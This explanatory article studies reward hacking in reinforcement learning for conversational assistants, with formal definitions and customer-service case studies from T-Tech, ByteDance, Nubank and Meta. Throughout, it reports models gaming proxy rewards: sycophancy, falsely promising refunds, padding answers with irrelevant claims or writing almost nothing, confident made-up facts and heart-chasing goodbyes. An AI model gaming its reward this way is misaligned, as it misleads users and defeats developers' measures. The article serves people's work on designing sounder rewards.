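# Reward hacking and unverifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for conversational assistants

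## How assistants are trained on a reward, and how the reward gets exploited

A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer people's questions and carry out their requests. The last part of the training is usually reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. For some tasks, a program can calculate the right reward. No program can do this for most of what an assistant does, such as calming an angry customer or advising somebody on a job offer, so developers use a substitute that they hope will rise and fall with the quality of the answers. Reward hacking happens when training pushes the substitute up but the answers get no better, or get worse.

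### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text, with no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

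Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect examples of requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, token by token. By imitating them, the model learns the question-and-answer format and a fair amount of skill, but it gets no examples of what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning fills that gap because it trains the model on whole answers that the model itself has produced, including bad ones. The model is called a policy here, meaning that it gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Training moves probability from some answers to others. Two assistants that can produce exactly the same answers are still different policies if one flatters one user in ten and the other flatters one in two.

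InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used only about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for collecting human comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Developers now run many more rounds of training, and some train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model, but they still use the reward in the same basic way.

### How scores change the model

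Suppose a furious customer writes to a shop because a parcel has arrived broken for the second time. The model drafts four replies, and a scorer rates each out of ten.

| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an instant full refund, which the shop's rules do not allow | 9 | +1.34 |
| Apologises, and offers a replacement or a refund once the parcel is back | 7 | +0.45 |
| Apologises, and asks for an order number the customer has already given | 5 | −0.45 |
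| Pastes in the returns policy | 3 | −1.34 |

The last column comes from GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. Its central quantity is the advantage, which standardises each score within its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the mean is 6. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. This calculation divides by the size of the group, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); some implementations divide by one less and get slightly smaller advantages. GRPO then makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule stops this adjustment once a reply's probability has moved too far in a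 single round.

This calculation uses only the scores. Training reinforces the false promise three times as strongly as the honest offer. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage, so the polite opening and the untrue sentence both become more likely.

The division also makes small differences in score count as much as large ones. If the four replies had scored 5.97, 5.99, 6.01 and 6.03, their advantages would have been exactly the same as in the table. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because dividing favours prompts whose scores barely differ. Omitting it has a drawback in mathematics, where a group with one right answer among many wrong ones also has a small spread but is worth learning from. With a subjective score, a small spread may well be only noise in the scoring, which GRPO amplifies. If all the scores are identical, every advantage is zero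 and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

A developer can also use a reward without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. With the four replies above, best-of-4 sends the customer the false promise. The model doesn't change, but the answers users receive shift towards whatever scores highly, so best-of-n can exploit a bad reward too.

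Since both methods pull answers towards high scores, developers usually add something that pulls back. The common choice is a penalty on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting model, and averages. Training then maximises

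average reward − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

If the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and training raises that to 80% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is about 0.83. If training instead makes a string of gibberish appear in 80% of answers, when the starting model would have produced it once in a million, the KL divergence is about 10.6. The penalty therefore strongly discourages strange new outputs but does little to stop training from amplifying a bad habit the starting model already had.

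### When no program can check the answer

When an assistant is asked for 17 × 24, a program can compare its final answer with 408. The usual reward for such tasks is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). This reward is called verifiable because a check can establish whether the model did the task. Unit tests do the same for code. Such checks can still miss flaws. A checker that looks only at the final answer is right about whether that answer matches, but, as Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working.

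No such check exists for the reply to the furious customer. A program could confirm that the reply names the correct order, but not that the apology sounds sincere or that a replacement is a sensible offer to someone who has received two broken parcels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats writing as a decision problem in which the main unknown is the reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the result is the text with that token added. Rewards for helpfulness, tact and good service are unverifiable, so developers have to build a stand-in from data or from someone's judgment. Three such stand-ins are in common use.

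User feedback comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or fill in a rating. Lambert also includes implicit signals, such as asking for the answer again, closing the tab or writing an angry message. But users can only react to what they notice at the time, and a customer who has just been falsely told that a refund is on its way does not yet know the claim is false.

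A reward model is trained on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single number. It can then score millions of answers that nobody will read. Wang and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The method reduces many people's context-dependent views to one number, and the model easily learns to favor features such as a confident tone or neat formatting because they regularly won approval.

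The third stand-in is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "gives the correct deadline for returns", which another language model applies as a judge. Developers can read a rubric and argue about it, which they cannot do with the inside of a reward model. But the judge's blind spots and preferences for certain wording affect the score, and anything the rubric leaves out adds nothing to the reward.

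### What counts as reward hacking

All three stand-ins are proxy rewards, which training optimises in place of the quality developers care about. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave that quality unchanged or make it worse.

The formal version comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

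J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing it can never decrease the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and bedroom, it may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy is unhackable because a higher proxy score never means a worse-cleaned house. If only the attic is rewarded, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). Roughly, an omission is safe as long as the things left out do not together outweigh any single thing left in. This standard is hard for a rubric to meet, since a rubric may contain several minor criteria and miss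 something as important as whether the shop can keep its promise.

An unhackable proxy is harder to find for a language model than for the robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't, because a language model can mix its behaviours in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. In a simplified version of the proof, two unhackable rewards must agree on a best policy and a worst one. Under either reward, any other policy is worth the same as choosing between those two with a suitably weighted coin. If the proxy matches a policy to a 60% chance of the best and the true reward matches it to 40%, then a coin with a 50% chance is worse than the policy by the proxy but better by the true reward, which makes the pair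 hackable. The weightings must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

No reward model or rubric will meet that condition, but that does not mean every one will be hacked. The theorem shows that a way to hack the reward exists, though training may not find it. The paper calls its own definition "arguably too strict". For example, a proxy counts as hackable if some excellent policy scores badly on it, even though training is unlikely to find such a policy.

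Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition excludes degenerate cases, such as using the negative of the true reward as a proxy, and supplies a threshold for hacking. That threshold seems too lenient for judging assistants, because a model that became more accurate in training but also learned to pad every answer may still do better overall than the base policy, even though the padding is a hack worth removing.

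Over-optimisation, a related idea, means training past the point where further gains in the proxy reward lower true quality. Experimenters have measured true quality rising and then falling as the proxy reward increases. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised assistant may also earn a high proxy reward on new prompts, even though the true quality of its answers has fallen.

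### Why the stand-in fails

Sometimes the proxy reward measures the wrong thing. A satisfaction rating measures how a person feels at the end of a chat, so even a perfectly accurate rating would reward a pleasant falsehood. Training on such a target encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. More data of the same kind or a more accurate reward model doesn't fix this problem. If a perfect version of the measure would still score the bad answer higher, the target has to change.

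A proxy reward can also measure the right thing with errors. A tired annotator may choose the worse of two answers, or a judge meant to check accuracy may miss a wrong date. Under GRPO, errors that fall at random on good and bad answers slow learning but largely cancel over many prompts, whereas errors that always favour longer answers train the policy to write longer ones. Even random errors do more harm in best-of-n, because when many answers are of similar quality, the top score goes to the one the scorer overrated most. Better annotators, several judges or clearer criteria can help.

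Other proxies are accurate only on answers like those they were built on. A reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote, and training steadily moves the policy away from those answers. Wang and colleagues describe a shift into regions where the evaluator had little data and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown in a traffic simulator, where average speed was a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove the way people drive, but the correlation broke down once reinforcement learning optimised for speed. They also found it in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences. The KL penalty suits this failure better than it suits others, because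 it keeps answers close to those the reward model can score accurately. Collecting fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers addresses the problem more directly.

Wang and colleagues explain all of this with one hypothesis, that rewards compress rich human aims into too small a signal and strong optimisation exploits what the compression lost. That seems right as a general picture, but it gives little guidance on what to fix. For the false promise of a refund that scored 9, the fix depends on where the score came from. If the customer gave it, the shop was measuring relief, and it should wait to see whether the refund arrives before scoring the reply. If a judge had the refund rules and missed the breach, the shop needs a better judge. If the score came from a reward model trained on replies by human staff who had never promised such a refund, the model had no basis for marking the promise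 down and needs to be trained on examples of such promises.

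## Deciding which parts of good service can be checked

The shop with the twice-broken parcel would like to reward its assistant for solving customers' problems, but it usually cannot find out whether a problem was solved, at least not in time to score the reply. A developer therefore has to work out which parts of good service leave checkable evidence and which depend on judgement.

### Why the outcome is hard to observe

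In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 680,676 customer-service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Customers rated only 17% of the chats. After 43% of the chats, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Repeat contact is probably a better sign of an unsolved problem than a rating, but it can take up to a week to appear, and a customer who doesn't return may have had the problem solved or may have given up.

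Ratings can also fall without a rise in repeat contacts. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent on a small set of standardised chats, while the rest handled all their chats themselves. On the standardised chats, the AI agent lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, with no significant change in repeat contacts. When the agent finished a chat without human help, ratings were 0.86 points lower than for similar chats handled by people, yet customers came back about as often. The researchers suspect that customers disliked the agent's way of talking. If so, training an assistant on these ratings would teach it to improve its manner, which training on repeat contacts would not do.

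Many companies settle for checking whether the conversation ended without human staff stepping in. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how the digital bank Nubank tracks how often this happens, the self-service rate, alongside a satisfaction score. They warn that improving one usually worsens the other, because sending frustrated customers straight to human staff raises satisfaction with the AI agent but lowers the self-service rate. An assistant rewarded only for self-service may learn to keep customers away from the people who could help them.

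Reading the transcript doesn't establish whether the customer's issue was resolved either. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) lists the customer saying "okay" or "thanks" before the call ends among its criteria for issue resolution, but a customer who has just been falsely promised a refund would also say thanks.

Economists call services like this credence goods, which *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) defines as services whose quality or quantity buyers find hard to verify. People ask about a returns deadline because they don't know it, so they can't spot a wrong answer. A persuasive wrong answer can also mislead paid raters.

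### Separating facts, rules and actions from the rest

Besides the order number in the reply to the furious customer, the shop can check whether the offered refund follows its rules. It can also use a log to check whether the assistant looked up the order before answering. The rest, such as the tone of the apology, is a matter of judgement.

An assistant's actions are the easiest part of good service to check. A program can confirm that the assistant called the right tool with a valid order number, though it may take judgement to say whether the call was needed. Companies can remove some of that judgement by requiring the call. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated customers, includes a customer who states a fact and then doubts it. The assistant should look at the record and say what it shows. When the company's rules already required that check, assistants met the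 customer's need in 108 of 126 conversations (85.7%). In the other cases, they met it in 208 of 809 (25.7%). The rate was lower because assistants accepted the customer's self-correction and moved on. The two sets of cases also differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, a log can confirm that an assistant looked up the record before agreeing, but not that it took the customer's doubts seriously.

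Compliance with a company's rules, usually called policy compliance, can often be checked with a yes-or-no question. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for handing a customer over to a human. A handover is due once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, and the assistant passes if its last reply makes a handover when one is due and not otherwise. Counting the requests is mechanical, but a reader still has to decide whether a message repeats the old request or adds something new. That question is much narrower than whether the assistant handled the complaint well. The check doesn't test whether the rule itself is good. If a shop's rule makes customers ask three times before they reach a person, its assistant could pass every time and still give bad service.

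The usual way to check facts is to split an answer into individual claims and compare each with retrieved evidence. The share of claims that the evidence supports is called factual precision. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta used it as a reward and found that it was not enough on its own. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

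In their later experiments, training on factual precision alone raised average precision across six benchmarks from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised precision to 74.5% but lowered this win rate to 36.9%. When the researchers instead added a reward based on a judge's verdict on whether the answer was better than the original model's, precision was 68.1% and the win rate was 54.4%. Compared with training on precision alone, adding the verdict lowered precision only slightly, and it stopped the model from padding its answers with true but irrelevant claims.

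In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with Meta's method and four others, and found no substantial improvement from any of them on a common benchmark. Their run of Meta's method used a tenth of the published training, so it doesn't refute the original result. But they also found that the method's reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the factual term outweighed the relevance term. A model trained with another of the five methods got the highest precision on biographies by writing almost nothing, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer.

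A claim check also measures whether the search found support for a claim, so a true claim with no evidence found counts the same as a false one. Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward built on such a checker will therefore penalize a fair number of true statements, and more of them if the checker has little evidence to draw on.

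### Checking what human operators told customers

A company with support staff has thousands of replies written by people who knew the job, and it could use them as an answer key. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. At the company T-Tech, they trained an assistant to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, which gives customers a bonus for bringing in a friend.

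A checking agent called Walker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each with the documents and customer records available to the assistant. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question.

Most of the unsupported claims were probably true. When developers inspected examples by hand, operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples. Usually, the operator had seen information that the assistant couldn't. Of roughly 2,190 claims without full support, about 1,130 concerned missing or incomplete customer records, 580 concerned general rules absent from the documents, and 480 concerned service procedures, such as whether the company could reconsider a decision. A model trained to imitate these replies would learn to state a customer's payment date confidently even when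 it had no way of knowing it.

Walker makes mistakes too. Its developers tuned it to miss few unsupported claims, even if that meant more false alarms. On 100 test examples, it caught 90% of the unsupported claims, but only 66% of its flags were correct. If those rates held throughout, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 18%, rather than the 25% that Walker flagged.

T-Tech used the unsupported claims to find gaps in the assistant's documents. For example, one operator had told a customer that an application's status updates within 96 hours. None of the documents contained that rule, so an editor added it. T-Tech used the supported claims as training targets. A model fine-tuned on replies rewritten to remove unsupported claims addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one fine-tuned on filtered examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers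 suggest that the removed claims may have included facts essential to solving the customer's problem, though they didn't assess how useful the rewritten replies were.

### A reward made from checked claims

Stoianov and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations. For answers in text, the reward is

R = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w_rule × w_traj

- p is factual precision. It measures how well the evidence that the assistant retrieved in this conversation supports its claims, so a correct fact recalled from training earns nothing here.
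- c is coverage, meaning how many of the operator's supported claims the answer conveys. If the answer misses what the customer wanted, a cap lowers c. An honest refusal to an unanswerable request gets at least 0.5.
- r is 0.2 × p × q, where q is the share of the relevant document sections that the assistant looked up. It is zero when the question needs no document.
- w_rule falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the answer breaks rules or repeats errors that expert reviewers had found in earlier answers. Revealing restricted information counts among the worst.
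- w_traj reduces the reward for overlong or malformed output.

A program can count tokens or sections opened, but a judge model, GPT-5.5, assigns p and c. So even the factual part isn't strictly a verifiable reward, though comparing a sentence with a record is much easier for a judge than deciding whether a reply was helpful.

Suppose an invited friend asks why a bonus hasn't arrived. Answering requires only the customer's records, so r is zero. The table compares four possible replies, leaving out the small extra penalty for missing the customer's need. The researchers first tried F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, 2pc ÷ (p + c).

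| Reply | Precision p | Coverage c | F1 | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the operator's supported facts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says only that an application exists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gives the supported facts and as many unsupported ones | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Gives the supported facts and reveals the inviter's bonus, against the rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

If only precision is rewarded, the nearly empty second reply scores as well as the first, and if only coverage is rewarded, so does the half-invented third. F1 ranks both below the first, but gives the second no credit for being accurate. The final formula gives the second a little credit and lowers the third's score further. The broken rule in the fourth reply affects neither precision nor coverage.

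Training changed the assistant's behaviour as one would expect from this arithmetic. The researchers tested each version on 500 conversations that the company's old bot had failed to handle. "Flagged" below is the share of text answers in which a judge found an unsupported claim, distorted evidence or a broken rule. The next column is the share of all outcomes that addressed the customer's need, and the last is the share in which the assistant answered in text instead of asking a question, handing over or leaving the topic.

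| Reward | Flagged | Need addressed | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The judge for the middle column doesn't check facts, so an invented payment date counts as addressing the question of when the bonus will come. Coverage alone therefore looks excellent if you read only that column. The untrained model showed the same pattern, with 68.6% of its answers flagged and 89.0% of needs addressed. Some of the apparent helpfulness that training removed was probably made-up information stated confidently, though these numbers can't distinguish that from a loss of real help.

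Unexpectedly, F1 also led the model to almost stop consulting the documents in early runs. The retrieval term r reduced flagged answers from 32.5% to 26.7%. Doubling its weight raised them to 30.7%, perhaps because answers then reached the maximum of 1 too easily, leaving less to gain from accuracy. An explicit penalty for breaking rules lowered the figure to 17.2%, and replacing F1 with the precision-led formula lowered it to 12.3%. Replacing the general rule score with specific checks based on experts' complaints produced the largest gain in usefulness, raising the share of needs addressed from 60.5% to 70.5%. It also cut flagged answers to 8.1%. The penalties for length and format barely changed these results.

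### What happened with live customers

T-Tech ran an eight-day A/B test with about 17,500 conversations in each arm, comparing the new assistant with the old bot, which followed a hand-written decision tree. The share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and the time human operators spent per customer fell by 30.4%.

Repeat contacts, which would make closing more conversations less meaningful, became less common. The 48-hour rate was 34.1% with the old bot and 28.9% with the assistant, and the five-day rate was 42.7% with the bot and 39.8% with the assistant. Experts who didn't know which system they were reviewing found at least one error in 25.9% of the bot's interactions and 9.3% of the assistant's. Nearly all of that improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Advice unrelated to the customer's needs rose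 from 4.4% to 6.6%, but the difference could be due to chance. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the assistant's.

None of this appeared in customers' satisfaction ratings. The average rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant, and only about one customer in ten gave a rating. If T-Tech had chosen its system by ratings, it would have had no reason to replace the bot.

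The A/B test compares whole systems, so it provides little evidence about the reward itself. An earlier nine-day trial is more useful here because it compared several language-model agents with each other.

| System | Closed without a human | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5.5 examples | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| GRPO with a style reward | 78.6% | 2.8% |
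| GRPO with the final reward | 84.4% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5, with no training on T-Tech's conversations, closed slightly more conversations than the model trained with the final reward, so most of the improvement over the old bot seems to come from using a capable language model with good documents and tools. The reward most clearly improved accuracy. Experts found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 0.6% of the final GRPO model's. These figures are better evidence than the offline scores because no language model judged the answers.

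### Why the better-styled assistant closed fewer conversations

The style reward in that trial was based on the reasonable idea that an assistant will satisfy more customers if it answers as experienced operators do. Stoianov and colleagues sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and wrote an answer template for each, with placeholders for amounts and dates. A judge scored how closely each answer matched the template's sequence of points, level of detail and tone. The researchers combined this score with one for meeting the customer's need and used the result in place of coverage in the F1 formula.

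The model learned the style. On held-out conversations, GPT-5.5 compared answers from the style-trained model and the final model against the templates, and the style-trained model won 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On 1,500 pairs of answers, GPT-5.5 also agreed fairly well with the majority of three human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But with live customers, the style-trained model closed 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the final model, and it saved operators much less time.

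The most likely reason is that the style comparison left out what mattered most to customers, which was whether the facts about them were correct. The researchers had told the style judge not to assess this because precision covered it separately, so an answer could follow the template perfectly and still give the wrong deadline. In the offline test, the judge flagged 23.5% of the style-trained model's answers, compared with 8.6% of the final model's. Customers who get a wrong or doubtful answer are more likely to argue, ask again or demand a human.

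Accuracy alone can't explain the results. Among the three trained models, those with fewer flagged answers closed more conversations, but GPT-5.5 closed the most even though 15.8% of its answers were flagged, a higher share than the fine-tuned model's. The style-trained and final models also differed in several parts of the reward, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of style. It does show that agreement with human annotators is not enough to justify a measure, because people and a judge who are both asked which answer is better written may agree on one that fails the customer.

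Offline measures can work better when they target specific failures. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues scored successive versions of a card-delivery agent on criteria such as whether it checked the delivery data, verified the customer's input and handled a card reissue properly. Versions that failed fewer of these checks also had higher customer satisfaction and self-service rates once deployed. The best versions cut failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37. However, the comparison covers only about ten versions, and later ones also gained abilities, such as reissuing a card without a human, that would have improved both the offline and deployed results anyway. Nubank was also revising prompts rather than training a model against the checks, so the agent had no training incentive to exploit them.

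### What closure leaves unknown

T-Tech can't tell from its data how many problems the assistant solved. Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contacts because, as they acknowledge, a closed conversation isn't necessarily a resolved one. But a customer who gives up on the bonus lowers the repeat-contact rate just as a satisfied one does. The published rates also cover each arm as a whole, so readers can't tell how often people came back after conversations that the assistant had closed alone.

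The drop in expert-rated errors makes it less likely that the extra closures were mostly customers giving up. But the experts judged what the assistant said and did, and didn't check whether the money arrived. The offline benchmark is an even less direct measure of whether problems were resolved, because it stops after one reply. The assistant could also only look things up, and human staff made any account changes, so the results may not apply to a system that issues refunds itself. A more direct test would check the accounts from a random sample of closed conversations some weeks later, at least for requests with a definite outcome such as a payment.

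### Adding the parts together instead

ByteDance combined checkable and subjective qualities differently. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a customer-service model, OlaMind, with GRPO in two stages. The second-stage reward is a weighted sum of nine terms.

| Term | Weight | Range before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality, such as empathy and natural phrasing | 1 | 0 to 1 |
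| Compliance with service rules | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Correct tool calls | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A rubric written for the particular request | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No prohibited terms or similar violations | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No serious business risk, such as promising too much | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Correct format | 0.2 | 0 or 1 |
| Excessive length | 1 | −1 to 0 |
| Hallucination | 3 | −1 or 0 |

A perfect reply earns 6.2 under OlaMind's reward. One hallucination subtracts 3 points, as much as falling from full marks to zero on dialogue quality, rules and tool calls together, but a reply can still make up for that elsewhere. A hallucinated reply with full marks on everything else scores 3.2. An honest but clumsy one that gets 0.2 on each of the first four terms, and full marks on the rest, scores 3.0, so GRPO would favour the hallucinated reply. T-Tech's formula multiplies by precision, so an answer with no factual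 support earns nothing however well it does elsewhere. But when one claim in ten is unsupported, T-Tech's formula takes away only a fraction of the reward, while OlaMind's takes away the full 3 points. A sum suits qualities that can fairly compensate for each other, such as warmth and brevity. Truth doesn't seem to be one of them, so multiplying looks like the safer choice there.

Gao and colleagues removed several reward terms one at a time. Without the hallucination term, the hallucination rate on their benchmark rose from 19.7% to 32.7%, while dialogue quality rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.07 out of 5. Without the risk term, risky replies nearly doubled, from 8.7% to 16.2%. The first stage of training, which had no risk or hallucination terms, produced the highest dialogue quality, 4.25, with a hallucination rate of 38.1%. Judges of conversational quality evidently don't notice much of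 what a dedicated fact check catches. These figures probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, since the risk and hallucination rewards use the same detection methods as the benchmark.

Live tests are therefore the stronger evidence. In community support, the share of sessions resolved rose by 28.92% and transfers to humans fell by 6.08%, compared with ByteDance's existing language-model system. For questions about livestreams, the share resolved rose by 18.42% and transfers fell by 7.12%. The table of online results doesn't include the starting rates.

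"Resolved" here means that the user marked the session as resolved. This is more informative than T-Tech's closure rate in one respect, because a user who leaves in disgust is unlikely to mark the session as resolved. But like other user feedback, it doesn't reflect errors that users can't detect, such as a false explanation of why an account was suspended. ByteDance's staff check a sample of live conversations every day, and they put OlaMind's hallucination rate after launch at under 10%.

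## Using feedback from real users as a reward

T-Tech and ByteDance trained their assistants on other rewards and then tested them with live customers. A developer can also train directly on users' reactions, and a popular assistant collects millions of these at almost no cost. OpenAI included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Such reactions are good evidence of what users liked at the time, but much weaker evidence that an answer helped them.

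### What each signal leaves out

Most people never press the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted about 200 thumbs ratings in some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, in a chat tool for programmers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The people who respond are also not a random sample. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a paper on recommendation feeds, notes that explicit feedback leans towards more expressive people. When an assistant is trained on hearts, every user gets an assistant that has learned the tastes of the people who give them.

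Signals that take no effort from the user cover more people, but they are harder to interpret.

| Signal | What it may indicate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer | People who don't click, and errors they can't see |
| Heart | The user felt warmly about the exchange | Whether the answer was correct |
| Another message within minutes | The user is interested | Whether they still lack a usable answer |
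| Long conversation | The user is enjoying it or getting work done | Whether they are stuck |
| Return visit | The assistant seemed worth coming back to | Which answer mattered, and whether the habit is good for them |

Users also tend to rate an answer before they know its consequences. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message to a partner will rate the draft before the partner has read it. A return visit comes late enough to reflect some consequences, but by then it is hard to tell which answer led to it.

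Han and colleagues tested whether quick reactions correlate with return visits. New users of Meta's assistant whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up corresponded to 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down to 7% lower odds. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product probably both give hearts and come back.

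Richer signals may predict preferences better. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that mouse-movement data made reward models much more accurate.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal because hearts were clearly positive, plentiful enough at Meta's scale and correlated with return visits. They labelled a million replies by whether the user had given a heart, oversampling replies with hearts so that they made up 10% of the data. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the label from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. The model's score, called P[Love], ranks a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

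The score also worked well for comparing whole models. For ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average P[Love] on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant using P[Love] and two reward models built from annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The researchers varied the weight on P[Love] and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

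| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Each arm of the live test covered at least a million prompts. The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, even with the great majority of users, who never give hearts.

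The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If it works like a standard reward-model score, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The rate of safety violations on adversarial prompts also rose, from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both trained versions.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

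Some conversations with the most strongly optimised version became absurd. In one, a user typed gibberish and the assistant said goodbye, then said goodbye again after every further message. Even the moderately optimised version once answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting.

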